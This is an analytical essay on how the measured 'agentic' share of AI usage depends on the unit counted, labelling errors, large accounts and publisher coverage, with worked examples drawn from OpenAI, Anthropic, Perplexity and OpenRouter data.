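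This scale differs from the one in the tool-call study, where routine health checks scored 8 out of 10 despite leaving little room for judgment. Readers who compare Anthropic's "autonomy" figures across studies need to know which scale each figure uses.

The June report compares Claude Code with a group that combines ordinary chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Claude Code had higher autonomy for 26 of 31 kinds of output, but the average difference was only 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article had one human prompt, while the median conversation in the other group had 13 exchanges. Claude Code users also chose stronger models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model.

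The averages are so close that a cutoff on this scale would probably separate agents from chat poorly. The gap might be larger if Anthropic reported chat separately from Cowork, which also handles long agentic tasks and probably raises their combined average.

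## Counting users, requests, tokens or cost

A publisher has to choose what to count as well as how to label its traffic, and the choice of what to count can change the agentic share more than most labelling mistakes do. The clearest published case is OpenAI's study of Codex. Johnston and colleagues labelled all Codex use agentic and measured use over the 28 days up to June 11, 2026 by both users and output tokens.

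| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People on personal plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

A person who tried Codex once in those 28 days counts as a Codex user, even if they used ChatGPT every day. The token shares are higher because people who adopt Codex tend to use it heavily. The table implies that on personal plans, the average Codex user got at least 20 times as much output from Codex as the average active user got from ChatGPT. In organisations, it was about ten times as much.

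A share under 1% can still be a lot of people, since The Next Web reports that Codex has five million weekly users across all groups. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* leads with the token shares and adds near the end that most people who use AI are still chatting with bots, and both are fair readings of the same study.

Token shares also depend on how the analyst averages them. Among engineers at outside firms with good job-title data, Codex's share of output tokens averaged 26.8% per engineer, but Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The lower figures are averages of each person's share, so an engineer who never opened Codex counts as zero and has the same weight as the heaviest user. Suppose nine engineers only chat and get 1,000 output tokens each, while a tenth engineer uses only Codex and gets 60,000.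 The average share is 10%, and the pooled share is 87%.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a recurring report on the company's business customers, puts Codex at 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June 2026. This is close to the study's 63.3%, but the two figures are hardly independent, because OpenAI applied the same label to what must be many of the same customers. The report also describes a second product, ChatGPT Work, as agentic, yet defines agentic use as Codex tokens. If OpenAI counts ChatGPT Work's tokens under ChatGPT, the 64% understates the agentic share.

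Growth rates can give yet another impression. According to OpenAI, weekly Codex users in enterprise legal roles grew 108-fold between February and June, compared with fivefold among engineers. Legal staff started from a very low base, so this growth is compatible with Codex producing only 1.9% of the average legal user's output.

### Testing the product label

The study's tool-use rates, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, are enough to estimate how far a product label and a tool-use label would disagree. If Codex accounts for a fraction *c* of all turns, the share of turns that use a tool is

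0.603*c* + 0.219(1 − *c*)

Codex supplies most of the tool-using turns only if *c* is above about 27%. On personal plans, where fewer than one user in a hundred opened Codex, it is probably far below that. At *c* = 5%, a product label gives an agentic share of 5% and a tool-use label gives 24%, with seven in eight of the tool-using turns in ChatGPT. Among OpenAI's staff the error would go the other way. At *c* = 95%, the product label gives 95% and the tool-use label 58%. (Both calculations assume that the two rates hold in every group, which they may not.)

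Labeling turns by product misclassifies Codex turns that only answer a question as agentic, and ChatGPT turns that run code and search the web as conversation. Counting output tokens probably reduces the first error, because those Codex turns tend to be short. It doesn't reduce the second, because a long ChatGPT turn still counts as conversation however many tokens it produces.

### Perplexity's stricter labels

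In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI search company Perplexity studied queries to Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, such as email or a calendar. They did not count web search or running code, on the grounds that these tools exchange information with the outside world but don't change it. They also dropped the rare queries that triggered more than one agentic call. This made each user's intention easier to classify, but it may have removed some of the most agent-like queries from the data.

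In a second study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared Perplexity's Search with Computer, an agent that can browse, write code, create documents and pass work to other agents. They included a Computer session only if it used at least one "do" tool because, they explain, Computer queries without one work much like Search. Classifying sessions by product alone would have counted those queries as agentic.

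The list of "do" tools includes code execution, which the Comet study had classified as non-agentic six months earlier. A query that makes Perplexity's software run a calculation could therefore count as agentic under the newer definition but not under the Comet study's.

The second study also comes close to a controlled test of how the choice of unit affects the result. The team found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person opened with nearly the same words in both products. The last column below is calculated as if those 20,000 sessions were a platform's entire traffic.

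| Unit | Computer | Search | Computer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| User queries per session | 5.3 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Machine time per session | 26 minutes | 33 seconds | 98% |

People sent more messages to Computer, the agent, than to the search engine, which is a little surprising for a product meant to work alone. This is perhaps partly because Computer paused for the user at least once in 38% of sessions, usually to ask for approval or clarification. The averages for machine time include some very long runs, but the medians are almost as far apart, at nine minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for search. The team left out Computer sessions without a "do" tool, so the gap for all Computer use would be smaller.

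Any of these counts also needs a time window, and the Comet study shows how much it can matter. People who got access on July 9, 2025 were 4.3% of Comet's users and 7.7% of those who ever used the agent, and they made 18.9% of agentic queries. For people who got access on October 2, the corresponding shares were 67.4%, 54.2% and 32.7%. The July group made nine times as many agentic queries per user, which Yang and colleagues compare with the familiar pattern of enthusiastic early adopters. But the data end on October 22, so the July group had about 15 weeks to make queries and the October group had three. Per day of access, the July group made less than twice as many agentic queries per user.

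### Why agents use so many input tokens

An agent resends its history with each request, and a short formula gives the total input. Suppose a task opens with *S* tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and each request adds *d* tokens to the history, mostly tool results. The first request carries *S* tokens, the second *S* + *d*, and the *n*th *S* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Adding them up gives

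total input = *nS* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

With *S* = 10,000, *d* = 1,000 and *n* = 40, the opening tokens contribute 400,000 and the growing history 780,000, for a total of 1.18 million. The last request contains 49,000 tokens, including everything sent in the earlier requests, so the agent sends each token about 24 times on average.

A task of 80 requests takes 3.96 million input tokens, more than three times as many as a task of 40. The total also depends on how the software divides the work. If four subagents make ten requests each, with the same *S* and *d*, the 40 requests take 580,000 input tokens. Two agents could therefore do the same job in the same number of requests, but one could add twice as many tokens to a platform's agentic total as the other.

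Most of this repeated input can come from the cache. In the 40-request task, only 49,000 input tokens are new, so with perfect caching the provider could reuse the other 96%. The cached share was similar in a real session. Willison (2026) reports that Codex worked for 52 minutes on a programming project and used 700,700 fresh input tokens, 32.5 million cached ones and 148,000 output tokens. Output was less than half a percent of the total. At API prices the session would have cost $23.28.

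### One month of traffic, eight shares

A hypothetical platform makes the units easier to compare. It has 1,000 users, who each send 20 chat requests a month, in conversations of five requests. Each chat request has 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Fifty of the users also give an agent ten tasks each. Each agent task starts with one user message and takes 40 requests. Each of those requests has 30,000 input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 300 output tokens.

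| Unit | Chat | Agents | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 20,000 | 500 | 2% |
| Users | 1,000 | 50 of the same people | 5% |
| Conversations and tasks | 4,000 | 500 | 11% |
| Requests | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Output tokens | 6 million | 6 million | 50% |
| Fresh input and output tokens | 36 million | 66 million | 65% |
| Cost, in units of one fresh input token | 60 million | 144 million | 71% |
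| All tokens | 36 million | 606 million | 94% |

All eight shares are correct. A press release could accurately say that agents now account for 94% of this platform's traffic, even though 95% of its users have never used one.

The cost row is based on the assumptions that cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, output costs five times as much as fresh input, and no chat input comes from the cache. A chat request costs 1,500 + 5 × 300 = 3,000 units. An agent request costs 3,000 for fresh input, 2,700 for cached input and 1,500 for output, or 7,200 in all. The agent request has about 17 times as many tokens as the chat request but costs only 2.4 times as much.

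Cost shares depend on the provider's price list, so a change in the discount for cached input will change the agentic share even if customers' usage stays the same. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* gives the price of cached input as 10% of the normal rate at OpenAI and Anthropic, 25% for Google's Gemini and 2% at DeepSeek. With the other assumptions unchanged, the agentic share of cost would be 71% at OpenAI's and Anthropic's rate, 79% at Gemini's, 63% at DeepSeek's and 91% without any discount.

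Caching makes long agent sessions affordable, but cached tokens can still be the largest item on the bill. At the prices in the example, they would account for about 69% of the cost of Willison's session, which would have cost about seven times as much without the caching discount. Willison, however, paid a flat monthly subscription rather than API prices. For traffic from subscription products, "cost" is often an estimate of what the tokens would have sold for, which the customer never sees.

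### Two figures for cached tokens

In August 2026, two figures circulated for the share of agentic tokens on OpenRouter that were cached. OpenRouter's Peter Walker put it at nearly 70%, while an a16z newsletter, which PPC Land summarised, put it at more than 85% and credited its charts to Walker.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the difference in *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). Walker's figure is an average over agentic requests, while a16z's is a share of all agentic tokens. An average over requests gives short requests as much weight as long ones, and short requests have less history to reuse. If half of an agent's requests have 10,000 tokens and are 50% cached, and the other half have 100,000 tokens and are 90% cached, the average request is 70% cached, but 86% of all tokens are cached.

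The August commentary on OpenRouter's data instead describes the 70% as a share of total usage. OpenRouter's later figures make that unlikely, because they put cached tokens at close to 60% of all agentic tokens in January and just under 90% in September. A share of 85% in August fits that trend, but 70% would mean a rise of nearly 20 points in about a month.

The distinction matters for estimates of the bill. The commentary estimates that agents, which used 5.2 times as many tokens as people on human-labelled keys, cost only about twice as much. That result follows from the 70% figure:

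5.2 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1) ≈ 1.9

But a bill depends on the total number of cached tokens, so 85% is the right figure, and it lowers the ratio to about 1.2. Both calculations treat every human token as fresh input. Output costs five times as much as input and makes up a much larger share of human tokens than of agentic ones, so counting it would make the two bills roughly equal.

OpenRouter's spending data are better evidence than any of these estimates because they don't require a guess about prices. November's agentic shares were 21% of requests, 54% of spending and 79% of tokens, which follow the same order as in the invented example. These shares imply that the average agentic token cost about 31% as much as the average token from other keys. Caching probably explains most of the difference, though customers may also choose different models for agents and for chat.

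Outsiders can't convert one of these shares into another using only a platform's totals. Stripe's *What 3.13 quadrillion tokens processed on OpenRouter show about the AI economy* reports 209 billion requests for the year to November 30, 2026, or about 15,000 tokens per request. That is several times October's average for human keys and a fraction of the average for agentic keys, so it isn't typical of either group. To convert the shares, outsiders would need the publisher to release the request count for each class.

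### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Suitable unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many people give work to agents? | Users | One trial counts as much as daily use |
| How often do people delegate instead of chatting? | Sessions, or user messages | A one-line fix counts as much as a day's work |
| How often do agents act? | Tool calls, or requests if those are missing | Software design changes the count |
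| How much new text do models read and write? | Fresh input and output tokens | The analyst needs cache records |
| What does agent use cost? | Spending | Prices and discounts change |
| How long do agents run? | Machine time | Waiting counts as work |

The total token count, which publishers of gateway data quote most, is useful for few of these questions. It helps with planning servers, because cached tokens take up memory even though they take little computation to process, and a16z's newsletter connects them to the demand for high-bandwidth memory. It is a poor measure of work. The August commentary points out that an agent caught in a loop of retries uses more tokens without getting any more done. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value even when it counts only output, since a short answer can be worth a great deal.

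Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking measures such as running time and the difficulty of delegated tasks. These measures can also mislead. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. That average can exceed 24 hours because the study adds together the running times of simultaneous agents. Perplexity's researchers measured elapsed time instead. Three agents running side by side for an hour would count as three hours in the Codex study and one hour in the Perplexity study. Both methods include time spent waiting for tools, so a slow test suite makes an agent look busier.

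The measure of difficulty is based on a count of users. In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users on personal plans sent at least one request that a language model judged to be more than eight hours' work for an experienced person. By May 2026, 25.6% did. This share can rise because people send more requests, even if the requests are no harder. If 1% of requests are that large, a user who sends 20 a month has an 18% chance of being counted, and one who sends 100 has a 63% chance. Heavier use alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because similar users would have had to send about 14 times as many requests. But the share of requests above eight hours would be a better measure of whether people are delegating harder work.

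Trends over time can also differ widely between units. If another 50 users of the invented platform each try one agent task, the agentic share of users doubles to 10%, while the share of tokens rises from 94.4% to 94.9%. If the original 50 users double their agent tasks instead, the share of users stays at 5% and the share of requests rises from 50% to 67%. If the agents improve so that a task takes 20 requests instead of 40, the share of requests falls from 50% to 33%, even though people delegate as much as before.

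## How labelling errors and large accounts distort the share

The eight shares for the invented platform differed even though every request had the right label. Real labels are sometimes wrong, and two numbers describe how often. Sensitivity (Se) is the fraction of truly agentic items that a method labels agentic. Specificity (Sp) is the fraction of truly conversational items that it labels conversational. If the true agentic share is *p*, the method correctly labels Se·*p* of the traffic as agentic and adds (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*) by mistake, so

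observed share = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to a method with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9.

| True share | Agents labelled agentic | Chat labelled agentic | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% |

A method that labels 90% of agentic traffic and 90% of chat correctly turns a true agentic share of 5% into a measured 14%, because it mislabels a tenth of the much larger volume of chat. Its errors cancel at a true share of 50%, but only because the two error rates are equal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grading model that recognises 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). This model overestimates the share of correct answers whenever the true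 share is below 75%.

### Correcting the share

An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

observed share = (Se + Sp − 1)·*p* + (1 − Sp)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed share + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the observed 26%, the formula gives 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 20%, which is the true share. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. If there is a third class, such as batch jobs, the analyst needs a table of how often each kind of traffic gets each label, and corrects the shares by inverting that table.

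The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, also called Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that is as likely to label chat traffic agentic as it is agentic traffic. The closer *J* is to 0, the more the division magnifies any error in the other inputs. Both methods in the table below are applied to traffic with a true agentic share of 20%, and the last two columns show the corrected share when the analyst's estimate of specificity is off by two points.

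| Method | Observed share | Specificity 2 points too low | Specificity 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.9 | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Se = 0.6, Sp = 0.5 | 52% | 0% | 33% |

Two points is not a large mistake. To estimate a specificity of 0.9 to within two points, an analyst needs about 860 items known to be conversational. *J* also appears in the variance of the corrected share, which for a very large log is approximately

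[(1 − *p*)²·Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ *m*₀ + *p*²·Se(1 − Se) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ *J*²

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of known conversational and known agentic items. With 100 of each, the better method in the table gives 20%, plus or minus 6 points (a 95% confidence interval). Because most of the traffic is chat, errors on chat matter more, and 160 conversational items with 40 agentic ones would narrow the interval to about 5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

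This formula doesn't include the size of the log, so labelling another billion requests with the same method wouldn't reduce the uncertainty. Published intervals usually leave this uncertainty out. Anthropic gives an interval of under half a percentage point for each industry's share of its 998,481 tool calls. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for Claude's labelling mistakes, such as its tendency to report human involvement where there was none.

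Sometimes the correction fails completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a model to check whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one set of films, the paper estimates specificity from only three known examples, and three of the four corrected rates are below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed share is zero, as it was there, the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. Counting tool calls would have the same problem with an agent that writes all its actions as plain text, because the count would be zero.

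### False trends

Error rates can also change over time. Suppose the true agentic share stays at 30% and specificity at 0.95, while sensitivity rises from 0.6 to 0.9 because coding tools adopt standard tool calls, as Cline and Roo Code did.

| | Before the updates | After the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents labelled agentic | 0.6 × 30% = 18% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% |
| Chat labelled agentic | 0.05 × 70% = 3.5% | 0.05 × 70% = 3.5% |
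| Observed share | 21.5% | 30.5% |

The publisher would report growth of more than 40% when only the software had changed. Correcting both figures with the old error rates would make the error larger. The first figure would be correct, at 30%, but the second would become 0.255 ÷ 0.55, or 46%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons between AI models when analysts save work by measuring a grader's error rates once and using them for both models. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. With shared error rates, the estimated difference between the models was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive. Two months of traffic can differ in the same way, so each month needs its own error rates.

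A change in error rates can also hide growth. If the true share rises from 30% to 40% while sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.69, perhaps because agents do more of their work inside single requests, the observed share stays at about 30.5%.

Labelling errors distort trends much less if their rates stay constant. The observed change is then *J* times the true change, and *J* is at most 1, so the method can only understate a rise or a fall. In OpenRouter's figures, agentic keys account for 8% of tokens in October 2025 and 79% in November 2026. If the error rates were the same in both months, the true share rose by at least 71 points.

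The two figures also put limits on those error rates. An observed share is a weighted average of Se and 1 − Sp, so it must lie between them. The specificity of OpenRouter's score, measured in tokens, must therefore have been at least 0.92 in October 2025, and its sensitivity at least 0.79 in November 2026. For the whole rise to be false with specificity unchanged, the score would have had to miss about nine tenths of agentic tokens in 2025 and catch nearly all of them a year later, which is very unlikely. But a four-point rise in sensitivity would be enough to produce the increase from 76% to 79% between October and November 2026.

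### Errors on large requests

When a share is measured in tokens, its error rates have to be measured in tokens too. In a set of 100 agentic requests, for example, 90 might have 5,000 tokens each and ten might have 100,000 each. A method that misses ten of the short requests has a sensitivity of 90% by request and 97% by token. If it misses the ten long ones instead, its sensitivity by request is the same, but its sensitivity by token falls to 31%.

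By the same arithmetic, labelling errors can distort OpenRouter's figures for human use more than its figures for agentic use. In October 2026, the average request on an agentic key was about 25 times as long as the average request on a human key. If one in every 100 requests on human keys actually came from an agent and was of typical length for one, it would account for about a quarter of the tokens counted as human. One chat request among 100 on agentic keys would account for less than a tenth of a percent of the tokens counted as agentic.

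An error rate measured in one unit can't be used to correct a share measured in another. *Catching One in Five* measured sensitivity by type of defect but the observed rate by turn, so it presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations. A publisher that labels whole API keys would have to check its labels on keys and then weight each key by its tokens, because mislabelling one large key could distort the share more than mislabelling a thousand small ones.

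### When one account moves the total

One key matters more when traffic is more concentrated. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on Alibaba's cloud service, where a client can be one person or an application with many users. Over 48 hours, 29 of the 2,412 clients of one small model made 90% of the requests. A reasoning model's traffic was less concentrated, but ten of its 25,913 clients made half of the requests. They found that most large clients changed little except in how many requests they sent, and that these changes in volume explained much of the apparent change in the total traffic.

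Customer spending at the large AI companies is less concentrated than that but still uneven. According to Sacra, an investment research site, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than 10%. The gap between heavy and typical users may also be growing. OpenAI reports that business customers in the top tenth for AI use now generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

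Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the May 2025 spike in OpenRouter's tool-call chart largely to "one sizable account" that briefly raised overall volumes, but they don't publish the series without that account.

If an account sends a fraction *w* of all tokens, the share changes when the account is included by

*w* × (the account's own share − everyone else's share)

On a platform where 10% of tokens come from tool-call requests, a new account that sends 9% of all tokens, all in such requests, raises that share to about 18%. A roleplay app of the same size would lower it only to about 9%. Large agentic accounts therefore shift the share much more than large chat accounts do when agentic use is rare, and the opposite is true when it is common.

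The May spike was easy to recognise because it ended. If the same account had kept sending requests, the chart would have shown a step up and then a plateau, which most readers would interpret as adoption. They might have been right if the account belonged to an app with thousands of users.

A leave-one-account-out check shows how much the share depends on any single account. The analyst recalculates the share once for each account, with that account removed, and reports the lowest and highest results. In the example above, removing the new account would lower the share from 18% to 10%. The recalculated shares don't correct the original figure, because the large account's traffic is real and belongs in the platform's total.

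The check can miss accounts that act together. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, found that many users of one popular model became active within the same period. They suggest that the accounts may have been related, perhaps created to spread traffic and stay under the platform's limits. Removing such accounts one at a time would change little, so an analyst should also remove accounts that use the same app or share billing details as a group.

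Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because publishers usually release only totals. Nixon and colleagues released records of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 anonymised users over a year, with times and token counts for each request. The listed fields don't include a finish reason, so outsiders can't use them to reproduce OpenRouter's tool-call chart, but they can test trends in prompt length. Weighting affects those trends too. Median input per request stayed broadly stable over the year, even though users who joined later typically sent longer prompts.

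### Samples drawn from a few accounts

Large accounts also make samples less informative than they look. Requests from one account tend to resemble each other, so the hundredth request adds little to what the first few showed. If a sample has *n* requests, with *m* from each account, it is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent requests, where *ρ* is the correlation between the labels of two requests from the same account. With 100 requests from each of 100 accounts and *ρ* = 0.5, a sample of 10,000 is worth about 200. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is then 7 points rather than 1.

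A random draw from the complete log avoids this problem if the analyst only wants the share for that log. The problem returns when an analyst chooses accounts first, for example because customers consent one account at a time, or uses this month's accounts to predict next month's share. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) uses television news images in which software identifies politicians. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value less than 60% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

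One remedy is to resample whole accounts. The analyst draws accounts at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original sample, then calculates the share. After 10,000 rounds of this, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples scientific papers instead of accounts and redraws sensitivity and specificity in each round, so the interval also reflects labelling errors. If a single account dominates the sample, it will be missing from about 37% of the rounds, and the results will fall into two separate groups. The analyst should then report the share with and without that account.

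### Where known labels come from

All these corrections need some traffic whose true label is known. A company's own products are the easiest source, but a product name isn't a true label, since about four in ten Codex turns used no external tool. Other company records, such as job titles, can also help. Johnston and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts Codex users by type of work by comparing its labels with the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. The classifier put over 90% of engineers among developers and over 90% of sales staff among general knowledge workers. This is encouraging, but people at OpenAI may use Codex in more recognisable ways than its customers do.

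Volunteers' logs cover a wider range of users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 14,789 exported sessions with 5,785 from *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues' collection of logs from open-source developers. *AgentLogs* is much larger, with 635,886 sessions, but nearly all of them come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *AgentLogs* notes that *SWE-chat* favours successful sessions, because it includes only logs that developers committed. A method tested on these logs may look more sensitive than it is, because failed and abandoned runs are probably harder to recognise.

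A more basic limit is that these collections contain only coding agents, so they can measure sensitivity but not specificity, which matters more when agentic use is rare. Public chat collections could fill part of the gap. Nixon and colleagues list two, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about a million conversations each. But ordinary chats are easier to classify than long roleplays, chatbots with search tools and nightly batch jobs.

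A publisher can create those cases as test traffic by running a roleplay, a batch job and several coding agents on separate keys, then checking how its system labels them. Repeating the test whenever a popular coding tool releases an update would reveal any change in sensitivity before it appeared in a chart as growth. Test traffic can't supply overall error rates, however, because it doesn't show how common each case is among real customers.

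To measure labelling errors, a publisher needs a random sample of real traffic labelled by people, who either read the text or ask customers what they use each key for. The labellers shouldn't see the automatic label first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its form displayed the model's verdict, which biases human answers towards that verdict and makes the model look more accurate.

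If the published share counts tokens, the sample should favour large requests. When a request's chance of selection is proportional to its token count, the fraction of the sample labelled agentic directly estimates the agentic share of tokens. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) shows how to combine model-made labels with samples drawn with unequal chances, including samples of whole groups.

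### Combining a small trusted sample with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods for using both kinds of label together. In its simplest form,

estimate = people's share in the sample + *λ* × (model's share of all traffic − model's share in the sample)

where *λ* sets how much weight the model's labels get. Say a model labels a million requests and calls 26% of them agentic. People label 500 of these, chosen at random, and find that 21% are agentic, while the model's figure for the same 500 is 27%. The sample evidently contains slightly too many agentic requests. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 21 + (26 − 27) = 20%.

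The model's bias cancels because it appears in both of its shares. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the model is biased. More accurate model labels narrow the interval. If the model wrongly labelled 40 of the 500 as agentic and missed ten real agents, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the human labels alone. Choosing the best *λ*, about 0.68 here, reduces the margin to 2.4.

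*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly *R*², the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. In the example, *R*² is about 0.54, so 500 human labels combined with the model's labels give about the same precision as nearly 1,100 human labels alone.

The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't always provide this saving. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same number of human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can give a narrower interval, even at a true share of 50%. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, was accurate enough. Prediction-powered inference works better with poor model labels because it can reduce *λ*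 towards zero and rely on the human labels.

The two methods also make different assumptions about old labels. If the true share has risen from 20% to 50% since people labelled the sample, but sensitivity and specificity have both stayed at 0.9, the observed share is now 50%. Prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 1 would subtract the old six-point bias and give 44%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 50%. But Rogan–Gladen fails when the error rates themselves change, as in the false trend above. Labelling a fresh random sample each period protects against both problems, and a few hundred labels a month is a small cost for a company with billions of requests.

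Fresh labels still have to come from a fair sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that if the chance of having a label depends on the unseen answer, every method is biased, including a simple average of the human labels. This could easily happen with agentic traffic if companies with valuable agents refuse to let anyone read their requests. A sample of consenting customers would then contain too few agents, and no formula could correct the shortfall from that sample alone. Song and colleagues also warn that using the same labels to build a classifier and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

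Large accounts matter here as well, because most of these methods assume independent requests. Broska and Howes extend prediction-powered inference to groups in which people have labelled only some items, and provide formulas for comparing ways to spread the labels. Five labels from each of 100 accounts are usually more informative about a platform than 100 labels from each of five accounts. But the second design may take less work, since a reviewer has to work out only once what each customer's software does.

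### Error information to publish with a share

A publisher could fit the necessary information into a short table. The figures here are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit and traffic | Input and output tokens, all API keys, March |
| Observed share | 26% |
| Sensitivity, by token | 0.90, from 40 known agentic keys |
| Specificity, by token | 0.90, from 160 known conversational or batch keys |
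| Source of the known labels | Random sample of keys, labelled by people who did not see the score |
| Corrected share | 20%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 28% from resampling accounts |
| Largest account | 9% of tokens |
| Observed share with any one account removed | 19% to 28% |
| Changes since the last figure | New version of the score on March 10, one major coding tool switched to standard tool calls |

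None of these items reveals a customer's text. A company that doesn't want to disclose the size of its largest account could give a range instead. For a trend, the publisher would need to give the error rates for both dates. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group in a comparison, along with the difference between the two values and the interval for that difference. If the interval is far from zero, the two shares need separate corrections before anyone compares them.

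## Who publishes the figures and what traffic they see

Even if a publisher corrects every labelling error, its figures cover only its own traffic. Readers usually want to know about AI use in general, and each company sees only part of it.

According to SaaStr's account of Clark's talk, OpenRouter's 28 trillion tokens a week are roughly 1% of all global inference (the running of trained models). That implies about 2,800 trillion tokens a week worldwide, but SaaStr doesn't explain where the total comes from. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day, at least 2.5 times the earlier weekly rate. Global inference has presumably grown too, so OpenRouter's share could have risen or fallen.

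One percent would be an enormous sample if it were random. But OpenRouter's customers chose to use a gateway, and most AI users never do. If agentic keys use 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, and OpenRouter handles 1% of the world's, then the worldwide agentic share is

0.01 × 0.79 + 0.99 × (agentic share everywhere else)

Without information about the rest of the traffic, the overall share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%. We can generalize from OpenRouter's figure only to the extent that its customers resemble everyone else.

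Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform "a representative lens" on AI use because of its scale and because more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States. In their limitations section, they more cautiously describe the data as a partial view that leaves out enterprise usage, self-hosted models and companies' closed internal systems. SaaStr also treats the even split between the US and the rest of the world as a sign that the data are a fair proxy for global trends. Geographic spread is weak evidence for this, though, because a platform's users can come from many countries and still be mostly programmers.

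The kind of work people do is a better test. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares several sources by occupation.

| Source | What it counts | Share in computer and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| World workforce | Workers | 1.8% |
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Perplexity's Comet | Agent queries | 30.4% |
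| Claude.ai | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | Usage | 36.6% |
| Anthropic's API | Usage | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58.0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because token counts give extra weight to long programming requests, and Microsoft's method spreads each activity over several occupations. Still, both API sources contain much more programming, where agents are most common, than the chat products do. OpenRouter also has an unusual amount of roleplay, about 17% of its tokens in Stein's table, which lowers its agentic share.

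### What each publisher misses

Several large bodies of traffic are missing from some or all of the published figures.

| Missing traffic | Missing from | Likely effect on the agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat apps | Gateways, and reports on API traffic alone | Too high, because most of this use is chat |
| Subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex | Gateways | Too low |
| AI companies' own staff | Gateways, and figures for customers only | Too low, since OpenAI's staff get nearly all their output from Codex |
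| Agent runs with no person present | Anthropic's studies of interactive Claude Code sessions | Too low |
| Models that cloud companies resell | Gateways, and laboratories' reports on their own APIs | Unclear |
| Open models on private machines | Nearly all published figures | Unclear |

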